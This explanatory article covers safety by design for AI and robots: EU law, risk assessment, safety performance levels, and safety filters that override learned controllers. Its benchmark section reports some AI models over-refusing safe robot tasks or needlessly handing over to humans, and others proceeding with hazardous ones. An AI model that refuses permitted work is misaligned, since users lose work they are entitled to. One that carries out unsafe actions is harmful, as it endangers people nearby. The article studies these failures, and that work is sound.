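# Safety and security by design in AI and robotic systems: what it would take to verify them at every step

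## The demand for verifiable safety and the products it covers

In its April 2019 policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), asked developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to build safety and security into their systems from the start, so that the systems would be "verifiably safe at every step". The Commission also asked them to consider the physical and mental safety of everyone concerned, to keep errors and unintended consequences to a minimum and, where possible, to make them reversible.

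The request draws on two older engineering ideas. Safety by design means removing or reducing hazards through the design itself, before adding guards or warnings. Security by design means building a product from the start to withstand people who deliberately try to make it fail. Both ideas were developed for machines and programs whose behaviour engineers had specified. An AI system gets part of its behaviour from data, and some AI systems keep changing after customers buy them. Evidence about the version on sale may therefore not hold for the version in use a year later, which makes "verifiably" and "every step" hard to satisfy together.

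### What the Commission asked for

"Verifiably" is probably the most demanding word in the request, because it means somebody must be able to check that a system is safe. A robot that works for ten years without hurting anyone does not meet this demand if nobody could have shown beforehand that it would be safe. The Commission did not specify who should do the checking, against what statement of safety, or how sure the checker must be. Elsewhere in the paper, it wanted internal and external auditors to be able to assess AI systems, and it held that the less a human can oversee a system, the more testing the system needs. It also thought that a program that might suggest an unsuitable book needs less stringent supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer. So the strength of the evidence should presumably rise with the possible harm, though the paper contains no scale for it.

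"Every step" could mean every phase in a product's life or every action the machine takes. The context favours the first reading, because the Commission wrote of "all life cycle phases" a few lines earlier and, in its passage on data, listed planning, training, testing and deployment as steps. The second reading still matters because the phase of use consists of actions, and a robot performs thousands of them a day.

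The Commission named some of the properties that the built-in mechanisms should produce. A system should have a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong. It should resist open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate its data or algorithms. Its decisions should be accurate, or at least come with a correct indication of how accurate they are, and others should be able to reproduce its results.

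Mental safety was a less familiar subject in product law. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) noted that people generally used "safety" for threats of physical harm. It gave the example of humanoid robots in homes and workplaces, which might cause stress over long periods without touching anyone. It linked older people's sense of safety to secure relationships with care staff, control over their daily routines and being informed about those routines. A care robot that rearranged a resident's day without explanation could undermine the last two without causing an accident.

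None of this was binding. The paper built on guidelines from a group of experts the Commission had appointed, and the Commission stated that those guidelines created no new legal obligations. It encouraged companies and public bodies to try them out from June 2019. But in the 2020 report, the Commission judged the EU's existing product-safety laws against the sentence and found gaps in several of them, including the Machinery Directive of 2006, which still governs industrial robots.

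### How a robot or AI product is put together

One example is a warehouse robot with an arm on a wheeled base, which fetches boxes from shelves while people work in the same aisles. Cameras supply images, and a laser scanner measures distances. A learned model uses this data to estimate which shapes are boxes, which are people and where best to grip. Conventional software, which programmers wrote as explicit rules, plans the route, limits the speed and commands a stop when something comes too close. Actuators (the motors, brakes and gripper) carry out the commands. A wireless link connects the robot to the warehouse's order system and to the manufacturer, which uses it to send software updates.

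Stopping when a person comes near is a safety function, meaning that it carries out a protective measure and its failure would raise a risk. In this robot it depends on nearly every part. The camera has to capture the person, the model has to detect the person in the image, the software has to issue the command and the brakes have to work. The Commission's 2020 report treated this kind of combination as a difficulty in its own right, because many firms supply the parts, the parts influence one another, updates arrive after the sale, and the network link exposes the product to attackers.

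The unfamiliar part is the learned model, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It computes an output *y* = *f*(*x*, θ), where *x* is the input, such as a camera image, and θ is the parameters. During training, a computer adjusts θ until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. During use, the model computes a *y* for each new *x* from the camera.

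The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call these two phases "building" and "use", and give a spam filter as one example. People label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, the filter learns patterns from the labels, and once in use it sorts new emails. A robot arm can learn without labels, by reinforcement learning. It tries a grasp, receives a reward signal based on the result, and shifts its strategy towards what worked.

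If θ never changes after release, the product contains a locked model. The warehouse robot's model is not locked, because the robot records which grasps slipped and which routes took too long, and uses the record to adjust its parameters. After six months it runs *f*(*x*, θ₁), but the manufacturer tested *f*(*x*, θ₀). This is learning after deployment, which means any change in a system's behaviour that comes from data it receives after release, whether the change is continuous or comes from periodic retraining. The definition of AI systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission's guidelines explain that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs. Because the definition says "may", a locked model can also count as AI.

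Other products, including some that cannot move, have many of the same parts as the robot. Medical software that reads scans has inputs, a learned model and often a network link, but its output goes to a doctor's screen, and most harm would come through what the doctor does next. A driverless car is built much like the robot and moves far faster. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, has no motors. Its actuators are commands that send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. The AI Act's definition can cover all of these because it includes systems whose outputs may influence either physical or virtual environments.

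### Hazard, risk and the specification that forgot children

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health" and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A robot's moving arm is a hazard even when the building is empty. The risk depends on how often people come within the arm's reach, how often it then fails to stop, and how hard it hits.

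Suppose that people step within reach of the arm twenty times a day, and that it fails to stop once in a million such approaches. One robot will then strike somebody about once in 50,000 working days, and a fleet of 500 will do so about once in 100 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how hard the arm hits. Halving its speed cuts the energy of the impact to a quarter, which lowers the risk but leaves the hazard unchanged. The legal definition of risk gives no formula for combining probability and severity, so it does not settle how many bruises are equivalent to one fractured skull.

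Severity also includes whether the injured person recovers, since a crushed hand, for example, may never fully heal. When the Commission decides which kinds of machinery need a stricter assessment procedure, it has to consider how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how long they spend near the hazard. The first of these is close to the wish for reversible errors in the 2019 paper.

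To check any of this, engineers need a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification and the system are right for the real use. *System Verification And Validation*, an overview from the international engineering association IEEE, distinguishes building a system correctly from building the correct system. One definition of *validation* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, calls for objective evidence about "a specific intended use or application".

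A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification for the warehouse robot requires it to stop its arm and wheels within half a second whenever an upright human figure at least 1.4 metres tall is within two metres. Testers walk past the robot thousands of times, from every side and in every light, and it always stops in time. A mathematician might even prove that it always will. Then the company holds a family day, a four-year-old runs down the aisle, and the robot keeps moving. No part has failed and the robot still meets its specification, but the specification doesn't cover small children because nobody had asked who would be in the aisles.

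The manufacturer might reply that children should not be in a warehouse. This reply concerns the robot's operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, users and circumstances for which engineers designed and checked it. A manufacturer may legitimately narrow these conditions up to a point, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires it to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers children visiting the warehouse on a family day, but it would be hard to deny that it covers a furniture store running the same robot in aisles open to customers.

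Children can also be missing from the training data. In 2020 the European Commission described a comparable case, in which fruit-picking robots already classified fruit with success rates above 90%, but a shortcoming in their data might still lead one to injure a person or an animal. If the specification includes children but the training images do not, tests with child-sized dummies should expose the fault. If the specification also omits children, testers have no reason to use the dummies, and the fault can stay hidden until somebody gets hurt.

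On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman on a public road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, and quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The crash had other causes, and the software was still in development, so this is not a clear example of a verified product failing. But checking the software against that design, however thoroughly, would not have corrected the omission of jaywalking pedestrians.

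### When the binding rules start

The EU now has binding rules for these products, but most do not yet apply. The latest change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed parts of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, the dates below come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* pages, and the scope comes from the *Cyber Resilience Act* briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald.

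| Law | Scope | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Machinery, including robots, and safety components, including software; not motor vehicles | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act (2024/1689), high-risk duties for listed uses | Uses on the Act's own list, such as remote biometric identification | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for regulated products | AI in products under certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
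| 2026 amendment (2026/1744) | Moves machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime | In force since 27 July 2026; machinery's own AI rules due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; full application from 11 December 2027 |

The amendment matters for the warehouse robot. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives vision systems that detect humans as a case where both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation could have applied. The manufacturer might have needed two conformity assessments (the legal process of showing that a product meets the applicable requirements), one for the AI component and one for the whole machine. Lawmakers therefore moved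 machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex that already held cars and aircraft, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. In exchange, the Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what those requirements contain.

Medical software remains directly subject to the AI Act, whose high-risk duties apply to it from August 2028. An office agent that books travel is subject to those duties only if it serves one of the Act's listed uses. A warehouse robot that goes on sale in spring 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation immediately, but the additional AI requirements may not apply until more than a year later.

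## Safety by design: removing hazards before guarding against them

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets the order in which the maker of that warehouse robot must address risks. The manufacturer must first design and build the machine to eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. It must then add protective measures, such as guards and sensors, against the risks that remain. Finally, it must tell users which risks are still left, what training they need and what protective equipment to wear. Strictly speaking, safety by design covers only the first of these steps.

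Suppose boxes sometimes fall from a high shelf while the robot is pulling them out. If the robot stores heavy boxes only at knee height, none of them can fall on anyone's head. A net below the top shelf would catch most falling boxes, but only until it tears or someone unhooks it to reach the stock. A sign telling people to wear helmets protects only those who read it and have a helmet with them. The net and the sign depend on more things continuing to go right, which is a good reason to consider them only after storing the heavy boxes low.

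Reliability is different from safety. A reliable machine consistently does what its designers intended, but it can still be dangerous if, for example, its arm swings across an aisle at head height. A weak gripper that drops one in ten boxes of foam is unreliable but harmless. Reliability matters for safety when someone's protection depends on a part working, such as a brake.

The best-known safeguard that engineers add to a finished design is the emergency stop button. The Regulation requires one on most machines, but only as a backup to other safeguards. Safeguards added late tend to get in the way of the work, so workers find ways around them. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, now requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's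 statutory accident insurers.

### A risk assessment of the warehouse robot

The Regulation requires the manufacturer to begin with the limits of the machine, which include its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the warehouse robot, the limits might be level indoor floors, aisles at least two metres wide, boxes of up to 15 kg, and adult staff with an hour's training. Foreseeable misuse would probably include staff riding on the base, reaching past the arm to grab an urgent box, and hanging a jacket over the laser scanner.

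Next, the manufacturer identifies the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt somebody. The arm can strike a person or trap a hand against a shelf, and the wheels can run over a foot. Two robots that meet in an aisle can squeeze a person between them, even if either one alone would have left enough room. The Regulation explicitly includes risks from machines that work together as one system.

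The list must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from how it intends the machine to learn. For example, an engineer can foresee that as the robot learns faster routes, it may start to take blind corners more tightly than it did during the assessment. It is much harder to foresee how the robot will grip a product that the warehouse starts to stock two years later. The duty doesn't extend to hazards that nobody could have foreseen.

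The manufacturer then estimates the severity and probability of each injury and decides whether the risk needs reducing. A trapped hand may be fractured, and workers may reach past the arm several times a shift, so this risk needs reducing. The manufacturer applies measures in the order the law requires and then assesses the machine again, because a measure can create a new risk. For instance, if the arm is made very slow, impatient workers may reach past it more often.

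### Weakening the blow

The kinetic energy of a moving arm is *E* = ½*mv*², where *m* is the moving mass and *v* its speed. An arm with 20 kg of moving mass carries 10 joules at 1 metre per second, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen a metre. Limiting the arm to 0.25 metres per second reduces this to about 0.6 joules, one-sixteenth as much, even if the camera fails to detect a person.

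At the lower speed, a one-metre reach takes four seconds instead of one. A lighter arm would recover some of that time. With 5 kg of moving mass, it could travel at 0.5 metres per second and still carry only 0.6 joules. But designers need to choose the weight at the start of a project, before anyone orders the motors and castings, which is one practical reason to consider hazards early.

A speed limit is part of the inherent design if the motor and gears are physically unable to move the arm faster than 0.25 metres per second. If the motor can reach 1 metre per second and software holds it back, the limit is a safety function, because people's safety depends on the software. Low kinetic energy also doesn't rule out injury. A slow arm can crush a hand against a shelf if the motor keeps pushing, and a blade with 0.6 joules behind it will cut. A 15 kg box in the gripper adds to the moving mass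 and raises the energy at 0.25 metres per second to about 1.1 joules.

### Safety functions and their permitted failure rates

Some risk remains after this, so the robot also needs to stop when a person comes near. DGUV explains that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires the designer to write down what triggers each safety function, what reaction must follow and how quickly. The specification also covers how often people will need the function, what happens if the power fails, and when the machine may restart.

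The designer also assigns the function a required performance level, from *a* (the lowest) to *e* (the highest), based on the severity and probability of the harm. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when needed, or makes it less likely to operate. The ranges below come from a chart by the automation company Pilz (2014), and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* has the same range for level *e*. The last column applies them to a fleet of 500 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year.

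| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

A dangerous failure means that the robot's stop will not work. It leads to an injury only if somebody steps in front of the robot before the fault is detected.

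Engineers can find the rate for a whole function by adding up the rates of its parts. If the laser scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ times and the brakes 3 × 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level *d*. To reach that level, the function must also meet the standard's requirements for circuit structure, fault detection, common-cause failures and the way programmers write and check the software.

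All of this counts as guarding, since DGUV places the standard at stage 2 of risk reduction, after inherent design. A robot with a level *e* stop has an excellent safeguard but may still have an arm that is heavier and faster than it needs to be.

### Why a learned component fits badly

Now suppose the stop relies on the learned camera model instead of the laser scanner. The sum then needs a failure rate for the model, which is hard to define. A relay wears out at an unpredictable time, but a locked model doesn't wear out. If it misses a crouching worker in a dark jacket, it does so because of what it learned in training, and it will make the same mistake on the same image every time. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure. It has a definite cause, and they can eliminate it only by changing the design, the production process or the way people use the machine. Ordinary software also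 fails this way, and engineers control these failures by checking each stage of the work against a specification. But DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI.

A model's detection rate can be roughly converted into an hourly failure rate. Twenty approaches in an eight-hour shift make 2.5 an hour. If the model detects 99.99% of the people who approach, it misses 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ people an hour, which is too many even for level *a*. For level *d*, it could miss at most one person in 2.5 million. Supporting that figure would take an enormous number of failure-free hours, and it would still hold only for the mix of people, clothing and lighting in which it was measured.

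The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes how the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification, so testers have no individual statements to check. It also describes how the measures against different risks get mixed up inside the model. In ordinary software, engineers can usually test the fix for each risk separately. But if a team adds pictures of crouching workers to a model's training data, the model may become worse at detecting people who carry boxes, and nobody can test the effect of the new pictures in isolation.

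The technical report also gives an example classification scheme. Class I contains AI technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III at the time of publication. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. A second scale describes what the AI does, from making decisions inside a safety function (level A1) to having no influence on one (level D). Learning during use is possible only at level D, and at every other level all training must happen offline, during development.

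Under this scheme, whether the warehouse robot may keep learning in the aisles depends on what each model does. A model that handles grasps and routes may keep learning if engineers have separated it well enough that it cannot affect the stop. If the same model also detects people, it may not learn there.

The technical report notes that some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It covers only safety functions and gives no method for using AI in inherently safe design, so it helps little with safety by design in the strict sense.

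A technical report informs engineers but does not bind them. The report's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for its first part from the German standards institute DIN. The successor was still unfinished in spring 2026, when ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is meant to provide worked examples, was a committee draft. Voting on that draft closed on 11 April.

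The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is newer. The industry association A3, in *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, called the 2025 edition the first major revision since 2011 and said that functional-safety requirements that used to be implied are now explicit. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use, the same three kinds of measure as in the Regulation, but its scope does not mention AI. It leaves out the hazards of mobility when an arm sits on a moving platform, so it covers the warehouse robot's arm but not its movement around the warehouse. It also excludes consumer products, healthcare robots, places where the public has access, and dangerous loads such as acids and bases. A robot that cleans a family's kitchen would therefore be outside the standard for several reasons,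 though ANSI, the American standards institute, points out that engineers can still apply the principles to other robots.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

That kitchen robot raises a harder problem. Engineers have usually treated robot safety as a matter of positions, speeds and forces. They describe the robot and its surroundings by a state *x*, define a set *U* of unsafe states, and design the controller so that *x* never enters *U*. For the warehouse robot, *U* might contain every state in which the arm is moving faster than 0.25 metres per second within half a metre of a person. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with decades of progress but argues that it is no longer enough.

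Sinha and colleagues consider generalist robots, which take instructions in ordinary language and might cook, clean, repair a car and look after a sick person. Such a robot could hand a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, and the child may choke even if the arm moves slowly, grips gently and hits nothing. Told to clean the kitchen, the robot could mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. The same blueberry is harmless to an adult, and either cleaning agent may be fine by itself. Sinha and colleagues call the avoidance of such harms semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and what people do with them. They don't separate it sharply from physical safety, because they see hazards as differing by degree in how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to occur.

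Sinha and colleagues give two reasons why designers cannot list these hazards in advance. First, to mark out *U*, a designer needs variables that describe it, and for the kitchen these would include the child's age, whether someone has cut the fruit, who has an allergy and what is in the unlabelled bottle. They consider it extremely hard to define a state space that contains all these variables and tracks how they change. Second, they regard listing all the constraints as "infeasible" because the constraints form a long tail of individually rare cases.

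They assert the second point more than they demonstrate it, and one can object that a single rule may cover a whole class of cases. A rule against giving small, firm, round food to young children covers blueberries, grapes and nuts, and parents manage with a handful of such rules. But parents can also recognize a firm sweet by sight. The robot would need a learned model to judge from a camera image whether this person is a young child and whether this food is firm. The argument therefore seems to hold in a weaker form, in which general rules shorten the list but much of the difficulty remains in applying them.

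Sinha and colleagues want designers to work on safety at every stage. Most robot training data shows experts succeeding, so they ask for data on failures and rare events too, though they acknowledge that collecting it could endanger people. They consider an architecture in which a planner that reasons about meaning sits above a controller that respects physical limits, but warn that the two can interact unsafely even if each works properly alone. They also want robots to have memory, so that a robot about to pick up a jar by its lid remembers that someone has loosened the lid.

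During training, they would have testers search for weaknesses and use learned simulators to rehearse accidents that are too dangerous to stage. They concede that these simulators predict poorly in situations missing from their training data. The finished robot should estimate its own uncertainty and ask for help when it is unsure, though too many requests would overwhelm the people answering them. Automatic monitors could intervene without a human, but to protect a generalist robot they would need an equally broad understanding of safety. The robot's hardware limits all of these measures. For example, a robot that cannot smell could serve sour milk without detecting the problem.

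Sinha and colleagues use building safety in from the beginning to mean working on it early and throughout development. The Machinery Regulation ranks measures by kind, regardless of when someone thinks of them. Soft materials count as inherent design under that ranking because they weaken a blow whatever the software does. Better training data may make the robot less likely to mix the two cleaning agents, but both bottles are still in the cupboard and the robot can still pour them. A monitor is a safeguard even if engineers plan it on the first day. Developers could therefore follow most of Sinha and colleagues' programme and still leave nearly all of the robot's original hazards in place.

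### How well models recognise such hazards

The programme relies on models that can recognise a hazard nobody has listed for them. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest measurements, testing sixteen existing models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. Each task combines an instruction to a robot with a scene, such as a handover in which the blade points at the recipient. The model can go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a human. A decision counts as fully right only if the model picks the right kind of response, identifies any hazard and proposes a workable next action.

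The table shows four of these models and one that Cui and colleagues trained. "Wrongly went ahead" means the model simply proceeded when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a human. "Restricted safe tasks" means it did something other than proceed when proceeding was safe.

| Model | Fully right, single images | Fully right, sequences | Wrongly went ahead, sequences | Restricted safe tasks, sequences |
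|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B (trained for the test) | 52.2% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic, had the best overall scores among the existing models and never agreed to a harmful goal. When it erred, it was usually too cautious. RoboBrain2.0-7B, an openly available model built for robots, went ahead in most of the sequences where it should not have.

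Recognising a hazard also did not ensure that the model handled it properly. When a task called for precautions in a sequence, and GPT-6 Astra had chosen the right kind of response and identified the risk, its proposed handling still failed in 27.1% of cases, even though a response could pass with only half of the precautions in the reference answer.

Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, which raised its score on the sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. The trained model no longer went ahead when it shouldn't have, but it restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks, up from 47.4%. It also handed over to a human in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have recovered alone, up from 7.1%. An owner would probably soon look for a way to switch the caution off.

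These figures measure judgement about pictures made by a video generator, and no robot moved in the tests. Part of the score doesn't depend on the pictures. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 50.3% on the single-image tasks with all the information and 32.3% with the instruction alone. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. When three further experts labelled a sample without seeing the answers, their majority chose the reference response 94.0% of the time on single images and 91.7% on sequences. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right kind of response in about 72% of the tasks, so disputed answers explain only a small part of its errors. Its 3.4% can't be compared with the failure rates of ISO 13849, because the tasks were deliberately chosen to be awkward and such a situation might arise in a home only once a week.

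Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe scenes that have the same layout and require the same movement, so a robot able to do the safe task can also do the unsafe one. Further training on safe tasks alone could make the models more skilful without teaching them to refuse unsafe ones. A clumsy robot may fail to carry out a dangerous instruction, and this training removes that accidental protection. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which tests eight such models on physical safety, also reports a tension between generalisation and safety.

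### Narrowing the task

A manufacturer could avoid much of this by building a robot that does fewer things. Risk assessment starts with the limits of use, and the long tail of hazards exists because a robot "that can do anything" has hardly any limits. A robot that only loads a dishwasher handles plates, knives and glasses around the people who live in the house, and a competent team could list most of what might go wrong. European law tends to favor this approach. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly for "a specific application", and it requires a learning machine's control system to keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". The technical report on AI and functional safety likewise advises developers to define and bound the operating domain as precisely as possible.

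Narrowing what a robot can do can even remove a hazard that depends on meaning, which is safety by design in the strict sense. Suppose a cleaning robot accepts only one sealed cartridge of a mild detergent and has no gripper that could open a bottle. It cannot mix bleach with ammonia, even if it has no knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, a kitchen robot that puts food on the counter and never hands it to anybody will not put a blueberry in a baby's hand, although someone else in the house still could.

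Sinha and colleagues could accept all of this and reply that it describes a different product from a generalist robot, which people would buy for jobs its designers had not thought of. A manufacturer might approach that goal by adding one assessed task at a time, but tasks interact. For example, one task leaves a blanket on a heater, and another switches the heater on. Ten tasks form 45 pairs to check and a hundred tasks form 4,950, not counting larger combinations. The limits also have to hold when the owner tries to exceed them. A cartridge slot limits what the owner can load fairly well, although someone could refill a cartridge with bleach. A robot that takes spoken instructions will receive requests outside its assessed tasks every day, and unless its hardware makes them impossible to carry out, a learned model has to recognise and decline them.

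Narrowing therefore restores the list, or something close to it, for a robot with a few fixed jobs, but not for one sold on its versatility. The maker of a versatile robot would presumably turn to another provision of the Regulation. The Regulation's safety requirements are mandatory, but lawmakers acknowledged in the general principles of Annex III that the state of the art may make the objectives unattainable. In that case, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach them as far as possible.

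Some home robots may not need the concession, because the Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment. A robot for hotel kitchens would have a weaker claim to that exclusion. Its maker could plausibly argue that no existing model recognises every dangerous combination of objects, but would find it much harder to argue that the state of the art offers no way to keep bleach away from ammonia, since a sealed cartridge would do it.

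## Limiting a learned controller with a simpler one that can be checked

A sealed cartridge would keep the hotel kitchen's bleach away from its ammonia, but the robot would still have to avoid hitting the cook while a learned model chose its movements. Engineers often leave such a model unverified and put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter is a separate, simpler component that overrides any command that would break a safety limit. In the Machinery Regulation's order it is a safeguard, so it comes after design changes such as making the arm lighter or slower.

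The idea also works when the controller is a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fighter dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. The system needed the aircraft's position and speed, a terrain map and the path of one simple recovery manoeuvre, but no model of the pilot's mind.

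If the warehouse robot has a filter that can stop it using only the laser scanner, a simple controller and the brakes, the learned camera model's failure rate is not part of the sum, and the total stays at 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not verify the filter again when the learned controller changes. But they don't regard a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the learned controller. The more often that controller drives the robot at people, the more likely it is that a brake failure will hurt someone.

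### How much room a robot needs to stop

Suppose the robot is driving straight at someone who is standing still. Let *d* be the distance to the person, *v* the robot's speed and *a* the deceleration its brakes can deliver. The robot needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so its safety margin is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

and the filter permits only commands that keep *h* at or above zero. With *a* = 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.25 m at 1 m/s and 1 m at 2 m/s.

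Speed belongs in the formula because a collision can become unavoidable before contact. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to keep the robot in states from which it can still stop in time, which are fewer than the states in which it has not yet hit anyone.

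In practice, the robot starts to slow down only after a reaction time τ, and the person may be up to ε closer than the scanner measures, so the margin becomes *h* = *d* − ε − *v*τ − *v*²/(2*a*). If the person may also be walking towards the robot at speed *w*, the filter must subtract *w*(τ + *v*/*a*), the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The table uses τ = 0.1 s, ε = 5 cm and *w* = 1.6 m/s.

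| Robot's speed | Braking only | With reaction time and sensor error | Person also walking towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.16 m | 0.72 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.40 m | 1.36 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.25 m | 3.01 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 2.60 m | 5.16 m |

A filter that waited until *h* reached zero would let the robot approach at full speed and then brake as hard as it could. A control barrier function is a margin like *h* that the filter uses to spread the braking out, by limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

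d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* is zero. The margin can shrink quickly when the robot is far from the person, but only slowly when it is close, and not at all when *h* = 0. A margin that starts at zero or more therefore stays at zero or more.

For the simple margin without delays, a commanded acceleration *u* gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). If α(*h*) = *kh*, the filter's rule for a moving robot becomes *u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1). With *k* = 1 per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s and 2.25 m from the person has *h* = 2 m and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 1.25 m it may hold its speed but not increase it, and at 0.5 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. With *k* = 4 per second it could hold its speed until it was 0.5 m away, but would then have to brake more abruptly.

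During full braking, the distance to the person and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so full braking always satisfies the rule. The filter therefore always has a permitted command, as long as the brakes actually deliver 2 m/s².

### Simplex, shields and barrier functions

Before engineers used barrier functions to override untrusted controllers, they used the Simplex architecture, first developed to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A common switching rule shrinks this set by the distance the system could move in one time step, and switches to the simple controller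 when the system reaches the smaller set's boundary. For the warehouse robot, the simple controller could just apply the brakes.

Switching can make a machine jerk back and forth between its two controllers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, using an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm keeps balanced upright. They computed an index *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* contains the angles of the rod and arm and their rates of change, and *P* is a matrix chosen so that every state with an index below 1 should be recoverable. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 and gave back control only when the index fell below 0.1.

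Strictly, the monitor should have predicted the index one step ahead, because a single bad command might push the rod too far to recover. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. This never happened in their experiments, but without the prediction they have only those tests, not a proof, to show that the pendulum stays safe.

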